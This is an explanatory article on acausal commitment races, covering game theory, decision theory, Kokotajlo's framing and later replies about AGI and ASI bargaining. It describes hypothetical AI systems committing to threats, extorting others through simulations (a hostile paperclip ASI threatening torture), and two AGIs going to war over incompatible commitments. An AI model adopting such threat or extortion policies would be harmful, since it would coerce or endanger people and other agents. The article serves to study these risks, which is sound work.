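# Acausal commitment races: pressure to commit early among agents that cannot communicate

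## What is a commitment race, and how could one arise without any contact?

A commitment race is a situation in which each of several agents gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. An agent is anything that chooses among options to pursue goals, such as a person, a government or a piece of software. A commitment is a change an agent makes to itself or its successors that fixes how it will act later, even if acting that way has become harmful to it. Each agent has a reason to commit early, while it still knows little, so their commitments can clash.

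Most of the literature on commitment concerns parties who can see or hear each other, such as drivers, unions and states. In the acausal version, the agents are so far apart, or in such separate parts of reality, that nothing either does can ever reach the other, and each knows of the other only by thinking about what else might exist. Whether a race could start under those conditions is disputed, and the dispute involves game theory, decision theory (the study of how an agent ought to choose) and some speculative claims about what the universe contains.

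### Chicken and the demand game

In the game of Chicken, two drivers, A and B, head towards each other on a single-lane road. A driver who swerves while the other drives straight loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A goes straight** | +1, −1 | −1000, −1000 |

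With these payoffs, A should go straight only if she thinks the chance of B going straight is below one in a thousand. Each driver's best choice therefore depends on what they expect the other to do, and a driver can influence what the other expects. Suppose A pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see it. B now knows that she will go straight, and his best reply is to swerve, since −1 is better than −1000. A wins because she can no longer swerve. But if B throws out his own wheel at the same moment, each finds out about the other too late and they crash.

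The demand game applies the same logic to money. Two agents each claim a share of a fixed sum, such as $10. If the claims total $10 or less, each agent receives what it claimed. If they total more, neither receives anything.

| | B claims $2 | B claims $5 | B claims $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A claims $2** | 2, 2 | 2, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A claims $5** | 5, 2 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **A claims $8** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

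Any pair of claims that adds up to exactly $10 is stable, because neither agent can do better by changing only its own claim. So the rules do not determine who gets what. If A has irrevocably claimed $8 and B knows it, B can have $2 or nothing. A follower is an agent that predicts the other's commitment and then does what is best for itself given that commitment. Committing is worthwhile because the other agent may be a follower. But if both agents expect to meet a follower, both will claim $8 and get nothing. Even moderate claims of $6 and $5 would leave both with nothing.

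### Schelling and Parfit on binding oneself

The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even $16,001 would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

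In an economics journal in the 1950s, Schelling studied binding commitments without practical complications by imagining a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely and everyone knows it. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other side can only take it or leave it. He then had the parties bargain by letter, which creates a commitment race with impaired communication. An offer binds its author on signature, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer may sign for $16,000 while the seller is signing for $19,000, and there is no sale, though both would have preferred a sale at any price in between.

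Schelling observed that a party has a reason to hold back if it knows the other side may already have committed. He also observed that a party that messages cannot reach has an advantage if the other side knows this, because news of the other side's commitment cannot deter it from making its own. He thought that real people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, so in practice the subject is mostly about the institutions that determine who can commit, how, and how convincingly.

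Strong commitments need not end in stalemate when the parties know each other, but strangers who can never talk lack that familiarity. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* builds on Schelling's idea with a model in which a commitment is a cost of backing down from one's demand. In the model, bargainers who know each other agree at once, and as the cost of backing down grows very large, the model predicts a single division.

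In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) treats commitment as part of a person's character rather than a move in a negotiation. He imagines people who cannot deceive one another about their dispositions and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them turns herself into a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out her threats even when doing so hurts her too. The others can see this, so they give in, and she can demand the largest share of anything they produce together or, with a big enough bomb, enslave them. They can defend themselves by becoming threat-ignorers, who ignore threats whatever the consequences, because a threat-fulfiller who can see this disposition has no reason to threaten them.

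Ignoring threats can still go wrong as a defence. In Parfit's story, a slave on a desert island frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. His former master later forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave refuses, the master carries out the threat, and both die. Parfit used the story to argue that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it, a distinction that recurs in the later debate about commitment.

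An appendix to the book comes closer to the modern problem. Parfit wrote that it could be better for each person to become a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer, yet worse for everybody if all of them did so, because each may gain less from his own change than he loses from the others'. The exception he noted is that nobody gains by going first if one person's change would cause everyone else to change too, but he set this possibility aside as unlikely in a large society. It is harder to set aside among agents who reason alike, even if none of them causes the others to do anything.

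### Kokotajlo's statement of the problem

Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), a post on a forum for AI alignment research, combined these ideas and applied them to artificial agents. Its argument concerns "consequentialists", a term he uses much more narrowly than is usual in ethics. A consequentialist in this sense considers only the expected consequences of its present options and ignores how those options came about, so it gives no independent weight to the fact that someone manipulated them by making a threat.

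Kokotajlo argued that narrow consequentialism makes agents both "bullies" and "cowards". Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, since it has no objection to threats as such. It will also give in to a credible threat, since giving in is by then the better option. Among people, reputation usually keeps this in check, because a child who hands over his lunch money today can expect another demand tomorrow. Kokotajlo worries about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation too weak, for that to help. He also does not think repeated interaction is certain to solve the problem. According to the folk theorem in game theory, a very wide range of outcomes can persist in a repeated game as long as the players expect punishment for departing from them, so a player can gain by fixing those expectations first.

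When two narrow consequentialists meet, each knows that both will give way to any commitment they learn of in time. So each wants to commit before it learns anything about the other, and wants the other to learn of that commitment before making its own. But each also has a reason to wait, because an agent that thinks longer will choose better commitments. *The Commitment Races problem* compares the result to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either pocketing the larger part of a growing pot or passing it to the other player. Both gain if the passing goes on for a while, but each would like to stop it one move before the other does. Similarly, agents would all gain from learning more before anyone commits, but each is tempted to commit a little sooner.

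This is also Kokotajlo's answer to the objection that intelligent agents would never bind themselves so stupidly. The pressure to commit acts on them early, before they are as wise as they will become. An agent may later understand exactly what was wrong with its commitment and be unable to undo it.

His main example has two AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). Each thinks for a while about game theory and then modifies itself to resist and punish bullying, but they settle on slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as the limit. When they meet years later, they go to war.

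Two agents can make incompatible demands even if both are reasonable. Suppose A and B have $10 to divide, and B has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution picks the division with the largest product of gains, which is $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, which is $10 for A and $5 for B, so A gets about $6.67 and B about $3.33. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their claims total about $11.67. Each sees the other as a bully, though both ask only for what a respectable theory of fairness awards them.

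Kokotajlo answered the objection that ruinous threats and fights are rare among humans by arguing that humans are bad at committing. A person cannot simply decide to be bound by a lifelong vow of revenge, whereas a program can alter its own code. If that is right, software agents resemble the members of Schelling's "cross my heart" culture more than real people ever have. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that AI agents' commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives anyone who wants credible commitments an incentive to hand over control. Incompatible commitments by rivals could make matters worse.

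Kokotajlo described his claims as strong, vaguely stated and "weakly held". He said he was not certain that the problem was a big one, though in a September 2020 note he ranked it among the most important things to think about. The argument also applies only to narrow consequentialists. An agent that cares how a demand came about may escape it, for instance by accepting unfair demands so rarely that no one gains by making them. Much of the later disagreement is about whether powerful agents would be narrow consequentialists when it matters.

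### Taking away communication

Suppose the two agents are so far apart that light from one will never reach the other. Neither can make the other an offer or show that it has committed. One agent's policy can still influence the other's choice through prediction, simulation or similarity of reasoning. Such influence, without any signal between the agents, is called acausal.

B can predict A without knowing anything about A in particular, by reasoning about what sorts of agents are likely to exist, what they tend to want and how they decide. If B reasons well, its conclusions match what A is like. If agents like A had been inclined to claim $5 rather than $8, B would have concluded that and might have acted differently. Simulation is a more detailed way of getting the same knowledge. B runs a program that reasons as A does and looks at the output. A may then wonder whether it is the original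 or the program.

An agent can predict others without modeling them if it knows that they reason as it does. Douglas Hofstadter, who named this kind of reasoning superrationality, described twenty people who cannot communicate. If exactly one of them asks for a billion dollars, that person gets it. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. A player who decides to ask should expect the other nineteen to ask too if they think the same way. The best strategy for such players is for each to ask with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38 percent chance that somebody wins.

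Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should treat connections of this kind, and they usually test their views on Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a very reliable predictor studied an agent yesterday and set out two boxes, one open and one closed. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

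Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. Today's choice cannot change what went into the box yesterday, so the agent should take both boxes and be $1,000 better off whatever the closed one holds. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, including news about agents who reason alike. It should therefore take only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the box holds $1 million. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, agents who take one box get $990,000 on average, while those who take both get $11,000.

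An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from an earlier or prior state of belief, whatever it has learned since. It differs from an EDT agent when the closed box is made of glass and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind even on seeing the million. An EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice gives it no further evidence about what the glass box contains. The predictor foresees this, so such agents generally find the glass box empty. The updateless agent leaves the $1,000 because that was the better policy before it saw inside the box, so it generally finds the million.

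An updateless agent behaves as if it had made a promise in advance, so *The Commitment Races problem* likens going updateless to making many commitments at once. This makes going updateless both attractive and dangerous. No real agent can work out every consequence of its beliefs, so it has to decide how long to think before it fixes the standpoint from which it will judge everything afterwards. Kokotajlo resolved to become updateless when he first learned of the idea, and he later wrote that he was glad he had no way to make the resolution binding.

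This matters only if the agents care about what happens in each other's regions, and some may. People care about the suffering of strangers they will never meet, and an artificial agent could likewise have goals about the whole universe. Suppose A wants gardens and B wants libraries, no matter where they are, and each agent's region is three times as good for what the other agent wants. Each gets 1 unit of what it values if both use their regions for their own goals, and 3 units if both use their whole regions for the other's goal. The second arrangement is acausal trade, in which each agent does its part because it predicts that the other will.

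But other terms are possible. If A gives only half its region and B gives all of its own, A ends up with 3.5 and B with 1.5. B still does better than it would alone, so a follower in B's position accepts. If both insist on giving half and receiving everything, the trade fails and each is back at 1. This is the demand game again, without any contact between the players. A could also make a threat by adopting a policy of filling its region with things B detests unless B complies. Such offers and threats have no effect on an agent that cares only about its own surroundings.

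On Kokotajlo's account, agents that cannot communicate also face pressure to commit early. "Early" here refers to the order in which agents' conclusions enter into one another's reasoning, sometimes called logical time, rather than to clock time. Each agent learns about the others through its own reasoning, and a narrow consequentialist gives in to whatever commitments by others it has discovered so far. The safe course is then to fix a policy before thinking too hard about who else is out there. *The Commitment Races problem* describes the acausal case as more intense than the ordinary one because many unseen agents may in effect be observing one's thoughts, so that bluffing is impossible and every further minute of reflection carries a risk.

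The obvious difficulty is that in every ordinary example, the commitment works because the other side sees it. Schelling called binding oneself a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other party can be made fully aware of it. A driver who throws out her steering wheel in thick fog gains nothing and can no longer swerve. Agents with no causal contact can never see each other's commitments. A's commitment can therefore work only on an agent that has inferred it without any direct evidence about A, would rather swerve than crash, and has not already committed itself.

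## Who commits first when agents know each other only by prediction?

Agents that will never meet have no shared clock to determine which committed first, so only their order in logical time matters. Suppose two programs, A and B, play the demand game for $10 without communicating. A reasons for ten steps about dividing money, concludes that most opponents would rather have a little than nothing, and commits to claiming $8. B runs for a thousand steps. While considering what programs like A would do, it retraces A's ten steps and predicts the $8 claim. B is a follower, so it claims the remaining $2.

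B worked out what A would claim and used that in its own reasoning, while A used nothing that B concluded. A is therefore first in logical time, even if B finished its thousand steps a billion years before anyone switched A on. In everyday life, logical order and clock order mostly agree, since people tend to learn of decisions after someone has made them. The two orders differ when one party can predict the other well. For example, a parent who knows that a child would refuse peas at dinner buys beans that morning instead.

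An agent's place in this order can change as it thinks. B came after A only once B had worked out A's claim. If B had fixed its own claim at step 200 and first thought of A at step 300, neither would have been first.

| | B does not predict A | B predicts A |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not predict B** | Neither is first. Each claims what it thinks will suit opponents in general, and the claims may clash. | A is first. If A claims $8, B settles for $2. |
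| **A predicts B** | B is first. If B claims $8, A settles for $2. | Each looks for the other's answer before giving its own, and there is no order until one of them stops. |

If A tries to find B's claim by running B's program, and B's program runs A's, the simulations nest without end. One of them has to stop simulating and fix a claim without knowing the other's. If the other then reads that claim, the agent that stopped has committed first. An agent can also reason about the loop without running it, by treating its own answer as an unknown and working out what would follow from each possible value, but what it should then do depends on its decision theory.

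The outcome also depends on how far B can follow A's reasoning. Suppose B can run only the first hundred steps of A's program. If A claims $8 at step 10 and backs down at step 101, B never sees the change, so it has no effect on B's choice. But if B can read the whole program and sees that A would back down, B has no reason to settle for $2. A therefore needs a claim that appears early enough in its reasoning for B to find it and stays the same however far B reads.

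### Can an agent win by thinking less?

In this example A did a hundredth of B's reasoning and took four times as much money. B lost because it could do everything A did and more. Kokotajlo accepts this result and concludes that more knowledge does not always mean more power. An agent that knows almost nothing can commit to war unless it gets a plan that favours it, and it can get its way against a follower that knows enough to foresee this commitment. Schelling's bargainer whom no message could reach had a similar advantage. B cannot influence A because A stops thinking before it could learn anything about B.

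Committing first helps only in some games. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that foresees rock plays paper and wins. A general who knows the enemy's plan has an advantage over one who does not. A buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the market price may each prefer the other to name a figure first, because naming one reveals information. Thinking less helps when the best reply to a stubborn opponent is to give way, as in Chicken and the demand game.

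These games also differ in whether an agent wants to be predicted. A rock-paper-scissors player with spare computing power could hide its move by basing it on a calculation too long for the opponent to repeat. An agent that claims $8 in the demand game wants its opponent to foresee the claim, so it benefits from short, simple reasoning that even a modest predictor can follow.

It would be odd for a rational agent to regret being able to think, since it can always leave some of its computing power unused. By this argument, B should have stopped after ten steps and claimed $8 too. But then both would have received nothing, so A would have gained nothing by its haste. If all agents want to be first and can stop thinking whenever they like, there is little reason to expect any of them to succeed. The right account of rational choice may therefore not give such agents a fixed logical order, though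 this is only a hunch so far.

*The Commitment Races problem* traces discussion of the puzzle back to at least 2009 and credits Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Abram Demski with earlier descriptions of its acausal form. Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, later pointed to a remark in the 2009 discussions that an agent cannot always gain by using less computing power, because its choice to do so might be correlated with its opponents making the same choice.

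Suppose A and B reason alike. Each can either stop early and claim $8, or keep thinking until it finds a division that both would accept. If A stops early, B very probably does too, and both get nothing. If A keeps thinking, B probably does as well, and they have a good chance of getting $5 each. An agent that takes this correlation into account no longer expects its opponent to keep thinking if it stops early, so it has much less reason to hurry.

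Dai thought this might be a way out of the race to think as little as possible, but he also found it an alarming basis for deciding how long an AI should think before it makes commitments. The argument requires that the correlation be strong and that the agents give it weight in their decisions, which agents that follow CDT don't do. It also doesn't cover an opponent that stops after ten steps because it can't take an eleventh. That opponent never chose to think less, so it made no choice that B's could be correlated with. If B knows this and is a follower, the opponent still gets its $8.

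Thinking less has a drawback even when it works. An agent that fixes a claim of $8 after ten steps is gambling on what sorts of opponents exist, and it could have chosen its gamble better if it had understood more. One might therefore see the contest as a race for understanding, which the more capable agent should usually win. Kokotajlo agreed that understanding matters too, but did not think it removed the pressure to commit too soon.

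### Refusing to predict the other agent

B got into trouble by working out A's claim, so perhaps it should refuse to do so. A driver in Chicken can do the same by wearing a blindfold. His opponent then gains nothing by throwing out his own steering wheel, and if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out his wheel. One driver could also add a laser scanner that beeps when the other car swerves. He would then know when it was safe to drive straight, but still couldn't see whether the other driver had a steering wheel.

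Avoiding information about the other agent seems even easier when the two have no contact. Either agent can prevent the interaction by declining to simulate or reason about the other. An agent that expects to lose can therefore stay out, so the game takes place only if both expect, on their prior beliefs, to gain. Critics of Kokotajlo's argument raised this as an objection, and if they are right, an agent can leave an acausal commitment race at any time.

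Kokotajlo replied that if B refuses to simulate A, B cannot predict A, but A can still predict B and adapt to B's commitment. He added that the refusal is much like a commitment, because B binds itself to act on its prior beliefs about opponents in the hope that they will foresee this and adapt.

The demand game supports his point. Suppose B puts on its blindfold and claims $5. If A looks, it sees a claim it cannot change, so its best reply is $5. But B could have claimed $8 behind the blindfold, and then A's best reply would have been $2. The blindfold that protects B from being exploited also lets it exploit others. If A is blindfolded too, they are in the top-left cell of the table, where each claims what it thinks will work with opponents in general, and their claims may clash.

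The two sides also disagreed about the laser scanner. Kokotajlo held that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to a driver with only a blindfold, who cannot react to anything. The other side replied that a scanner only adds information, and that going without one helps only if the other driver knows. So both sides ended up relying on the idea that blindness gives an agent bargaining power only over an opponent that knows about it.

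### An experiment on choosing not to see

*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) reports a test of this point on 254 people at the University of Copenhagen in 2006. Pairs of players divided 100 points by the rules of the demand game. Player A claimed first, and player B then claimed with or without having seen A's claim. Everyone kept the same role for 15 rounds with randomly chosen partners, and the experimenters paid out the points in cash.

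The experimenters varied when B decided whether to see A's claim and whether A learned of that decision before claiming. In one version, B decided before A claimed, and A learned of the decision. In a second, B also decided before A claimed, but A did not learn of it. In a third, B decided only after A had claimed. In a comparison group, B always saw A's claim. If all players care only about money, a B who will see A's claim should expect A to take at least 99 of the 100 points. Assuming that two players who cannot see each other's claims settle on an equal split, B should therefore refuse to look if A will know of the refusal, but should look if A will not know.

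B players learned to refuse to look, but slowly. When A knew of B's decision, the share who refused rose from under 40 percent at first to over 85 percent towards the end. The share averaged 18 percent when A did not know, and was 11 percent when B decided after A's move. The table gives average claims and earnings in points.

| | A's claim | B's claim | A earned | B earned | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
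| **A knew that B would not look** | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 | 92.4 |
| **A knew that B would look** | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| **A did not know, and B did not look** | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 45.2 |
| **A did not know, and B looked** | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 80.3 |
| **B always saw A's claim** | 60.2 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 34.6 | 83.5 |

When A knew that B would not look, about nine in ten players on each side claimed exactly 50. B earned 15 points more than when A knew that B would look, and A earned no less. But when B refused to look and A did not know, A still claimed about 60 while B claimed about 49. The players lost more than half of the points, and B would have earned more by looking.

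This result supports the point both sides of the argument relied on, at least for people. An agent that refuses to predict its opponent is in the position of the B players who earned 21 points if the opponent hasn't worked out that it refuses. In the laboratory, software kept B blind and A was informed of this, but an agent with no contact has to hope that the other will infer its refusal.

Other features of the experiment also made blindness safer than it would be between distant agents. Two players who cannot see each other's claims have an obvious choice in an equal split of the 100 points, but agents with different goals may have no equally obvious split. Only B could choose to be blind, so the two players could never both bind themselves that way. Poulsen and Roos also found that B players were more likely to refuse to look if refusing had earned them more in earlier rounds. An agent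 that commits only once, against opponents it will never observe, cannot learn from results in this way.

The players who looked were not narrow consequentialists either. In the comparison group, when A claimed 65 points, about 22 percent of B players claimed more than the remaining 35, which left both with nothing. When A claimed 80, about 70 percent claimed more than the remaining 20. This partly explains why B players who looked still earned over 30 points, when the theory predicted at most 1. Against agents that always take what is left, a first mover would do much better than these A players did, and those agents would have a stronger reason to avoid looking.

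### Committing first and looking afterwards

An agent that never thinks about others gives up any chance of acausal trade with them. It could instead avoid thinking about them only until it has settled its own policy. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post, develops this idea into a full reply to Kokotajlo. ASI (artificial superintelligence) is a system far more capable than people.

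The post opens with a story set in 2050, in which people with a friendly ASI run simulations of how history might have gone. In half of them, a hostile ASI has taken over the Earth to make paperclips. It knows that some civilisations will simulate it, so it tells them that it will one day simulate them in turn, and will torture them if they make too few paperclips. Shutting the simulation down wouldn't remove the threat, because something like the hostile ASI will exist elsewhere. The people check its code, find that the threat is sincere, and give in. Its demands grow until they agree to die out. According to the post, they should have committed to resisting all threats before running any such simulation, because the hostile ASI would then have foreseen that threatening them would gain it nothing.

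The other side can also bind itself beforehand, and then two sets of threats may collide. The post accepts this but argues that no one has to decide in a hurry, because there are only two deadlines. An agent must commit before it simulates the other and sees the other's commitment, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for others to simulate, even with a computer the size of a galaxy. Neither deadline comes quickly, so an agent that has not simulated the other can keep thinking for a very long time, and it loses nothing if the other commits in the meantime.

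The post argues that agents like the program that thinks for ten steps and wins have no power in practice. It compares them to rocks with ultimatums, so simple that anyone who thinks of them sees that they will never budge. A real rock-like agent is either too stupid to matter or the creation of something cleverer, which is then the real party to the bargain. Powerful agents come out of long, complicated histories such as evolution, so others can easily avoid simulating them. An agent that turns itself into a rock must therefore expect its opponents to become rocks too before they learn of its commitment. It does best to choose an ultimatum compatible with theirs, such as demanding half the pie.

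If both sides commit blind, their claims may still overlap a little. In the ordinary demand game, two claims of 51 percent leave both sides with nothing. The post proposes a gentler rule, under which an agent claiming 51 percent destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent. It also destroys half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51 percent.

Suppose both agents claim 51 percent and follow this rule. Each takes half the pie and loses 1 point to the other, which leaves 49. Each is now 2 points short of its claim, so each destroys 1 more point and both have 48. They are then 3 points short, which brings both down to 47.5, and their shares eventually converge to 47. In general, if both agents claim *d* percent and end up with *x* percent, then *x* = (100 − *d*) − ½(*d* − *x*), which gives *x* = 200 − 3*d*. Each agent therefore loses 3 points for every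 point by which both overclaim. Claims of 52 leave each with 44, claims of 60 leave each with 20, and claims of two thirds leave each with nothing.

The second part of the rule is meant to deter gamblers. Suppose one agent claims 70 percent, hoping to meet someone who asks for only 30. If the other agent has claimed 51 and merely destroys the excess, the gambler still gets 49, as much as it could have had by asking for less, so it loses nothing by gambling. If both agents follow the full rule, the gambler gets 28 percent, which is 21 points less, and the agent that claimed 51 gets only 9. When the claims add up to less than the whole pie, backup commitments divide most of the remainder.

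This works better when the claims are closer together. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* predicts that superintelligent agents will guess each other's claims well, since each can allow for the other's biases and its own. But Kokotajlo's two AGIs disagreed by more than a point or two. With the claims of $6.67 and $5 from the earlier $10 example, the full rule would give the agents about $3.33 and $1.67. That is better than nothing, but half of the money is lost, and each agent gets less than it would under either theory of fairness.

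### The flaw in the plan

The post appeared on 12 April 2025. In a note the next day, its author began to doubt the solution, giving it a 75 percent chance of working and worrying that agents might accidentally imagine one another before committing. In a note on 16 April, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw".

The flaw concerns an exception that a careful agent could write into its own commitment. Suppose B has not yet looked at any other agent and is about to commit to claiming $5 and never yielding. It considers adding that it will yield to any agent that became a rock before realising that B would make this exception. B would then get $2 instead of nothing when it meets such a rock claiming $8. The exception also does not seem to encourage anyone to become a rock, because it excludes every agent it has influenced, so B appears to lose nothing by adding it.

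If careful agents all add the exception, then an agent that thoughtlessly commits to claiming $8 beats them all. It wins only if it did not know this would work, so no agent can reason its way to this strategy. But agents that stop thinking early again do better, which the author had set out to show would not happen. The author concluded that the commitment race might return. He or she still thought that the rule for dividing the pie could keep a small overlap from growing into a disaster, but no longer claimed that resisting acausal influence was easy.

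B may still be wrong to make this exception. If B's willingness to yield affects how often agents turn into rocks, even in a way that neither of them works out, B is encouraging the rocks it yields to. A policy of refusing to yield to them might reduce their number by punishing the earlier decision to become unyielding. The author came to think that this could be the better reason to expect fair outcomes. It assumes that simple agents can somehow respond to the choices of complicated ones. The author suggested that they might, if complicated reasoning is made of simpler pieces that a simple agent can imagine.

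### Modelling another agent by accident

All of these defences assume that an agent can tell when it is about to predict someone else. That is plausible if predicting means running a detailed simulation of another civilisation, which takes planning and a very large computer, but much less plausible if the opponent is simple. An agent can hardly study the demand game without considering a player that always claims $8, and considering such a player is enough to predict it. Blindness therefore protects an agent less against rocks than against complicated opponents.

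Agents that resemble one another also have the problem that each learns something about the others whenever it works out what it would do itself. An agent cannot avoid this without giving up planning. Kokotajlo remarked that thinking about acausal trade is in some sense already engaging in it, so an agent cannot master the subject before it starts taking part.

An agent can run into the same trouble when it tries to write a careful commitment. Suppose it resolves to retaliate against threats, with a list of sensible exceptions. To find the right exceptions, it has to imagine the agents it might meet, and it may realise that agents of a certain type will threaten it whatever it does. If it is a narrow consequentialist, it will then exempt those agents from retaliation, which means giving in to their threats.

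Kokotajlo proposes that an agent postpone only the dangerous part of its thinking. He frames the choice as how long to run a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical claims and improves them as it runs. Running it for a long time may expose the agent to others' commitments, but stopping early may leave it with foolish commitments of its own. He therefore suggests a cautious first commitment to keep the inductor running but to think little, for now, about what hostile or exploitative agents might do. The agent would return to them only after it had studied bargaining in general and adopted a strategy with good properties. He thought things might mostly work out if agents were wise enough to do this before they stumbled on too much information about each other.

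An agent can put off thinking about other agents' threats until a moment it chooses. This answers part of the worry about haste, because the agent can still learn physics, mathematics and most of ethics before it commits. But it has to recognise a dangerous line of thought before finishing it, which requires some idea of what hostile agents are like. A filter that is too loose lets a simple threat through, while one that is too strict also blocks thoughts about agents that would have made good partners. For example, two agents might both prefer some joint plan, and each might be ready to do its part if it expected the other to do the same. They have to think about each other to find this out, and an agent that fears for its bargaining position may never do so.

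Postponing also leaves the agents ignorant of each other when they adopt their strategies, as they were when they committed after ten steps. They have had time to choose well, but their strategies will be compatible only if careful thinkers working separately arrive at nearly the same idea of a fair bargain. Kokotajlo's two AGIs went to war because their ideas of a fair bargain differed too much.

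## When does committing early pay against an agent one will never meet?

An agent that has put off thinking about others must still decide what to claim from them, and a hard claim made in ignorance is a gamble on who is out there. If A claims $8 of the $10 in a demand game with a distant agent B, the gamble pays only if five conditions all hold:

1. B exists.
2. B can predict A well enough.
3. B responds to what it predicts.
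4. B can do something that A values.
5. A can really bind itself.

A can gain from committing early only if an agent that would give way to it exists somewhere, not just in A's imagination, and has something A wants. This rules out agents with no resources, agents in regions A doesn't care about, and agents whose goals are so close to A's that they would do what it wants anyway. If B doesn't exist or has nothing to offer, A gains nothing by committing but loses little beyond some flexibility.

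Committing is more dangerous if B exists but fails to predict A. Suppose B claims $5 unless it foresees a larger claim. A can get $5 by claiming $5. If A claims $8 instead, it gets $8 if B foresees the claim and nothing otherwise, so claiming $8 is better on average only if B foresees it more than 62.5 percent of the time. For a claim of $6, B would have to foresee it more than 83 percent of the time, because A risks the same $5 to gain $1 instead of $3. A therefore can't expect to gain by committing early against agents that are too simple to model it, never think of it, or have deliberately kept themselves from predicting it.

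B may also foresee the claim perfectly and refuse the $2. Parfit's threat-ignorers would refuse, as would an agent that had already committed to $5. Many players in Poulsen and Roos's experiment refused to settle for what a large claim left them. Artificial agents may refuse too if they learn from people, or if they understand commitment races well enough to see what followers lose.

The last condition rules out agents that would reconsider either their demand or their own side of the bargain. In the earlier example of gardens and libraries, A offers half of its region and wants all of B's in return. B accepts only if it predicts that A will give the half and refuse to give more. B can never punish A for keeping everything, so A must be able to bind itself to giving the half as well as to refusing more.

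### How accurate must the prediction be?

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a version of this question in which one player moves first and the other gets a slightly unreliable report of the move. He found that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage. Suppose B is sure that A will claim $5 in the demand game. If B gets a report that A claimed $8, B assumes the report is wrong and claims $5 anyway, so A would gain nothing by claiming $8. They could still split the money $8 to $2 if B had been sure from the start that A would claim $8, but that split would result from B's prior expectation rather than A's commitment.

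Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) argue in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's result depends on assuming that the players never randomise. If they can randomise, his game also has an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) whose outcome is close to the one under perfect observation when the noise is small. When A's move is partly random, B cannot be sure of it beforehand and so has a reason to pay attention to the report.

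Prediction may also use a lot of resources, especially if it takes a detailed simulation. Morgan and Vardy (2013) showed in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader makes payoffs the same as if nobody could observe the leader. A follower that already knows what to expect will not pay to check, and a leader that nobody checks gains nothing by committing. But in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) studied contests in which the second player can choose how precise a signal to pay for, and found an equilibrium with randomisation that fully preserves the value of commitment.

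Some laboratory evidence also goes against Bagwell's prediction that the first mover's advantage vanishes. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a test of four versions of a game similar to his, each with a signal of different quality. The results for experienced players did not support the prediction.

B cannot observe A, so it has to predict A's claim by reasoning alone. If B concludes that agents of A's general kind claim $5, it will expect $5 from A even if A claims $8. Committing helps A only if B's prediction would have been different had A chosen differently. A rough prediction based on what most agents are like may be accurate on average without meeting this condition.

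### A model with three kinds of agent

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the value of committing depends on the mix of agents. Two agents meet when each predicts the other, and they split ten units by the rules of the demand game. A share *f* of agents are followers, which take whatever a committed agent leaves and split equally with each other. A share *e* are committed to an equal split, so they claim 5 and accept no less. The remaining share, *h*, are committed to taking 8. The table gives the payoff to the agent in each row.

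| | Meets a follower | Meets an agent fixed on 5 | Meets an agent fixed on 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follower** | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **Fixed on 5** | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Fixed on 8** | 8 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that commits to 8 gets 8 from followers and nothing from anyone else, so it earns 8*f* on average. An agent that stays flexible earns 5(*f* + *e*) + 2*h*. The three shares add up to 1, so *h* = 1 − *f* − *e*, and committing is better when

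8*f* > 5(*f* + *e*) + 2(1 − *f* − *e*), which simplifies to *f* > (2 + 3*e*)/5.

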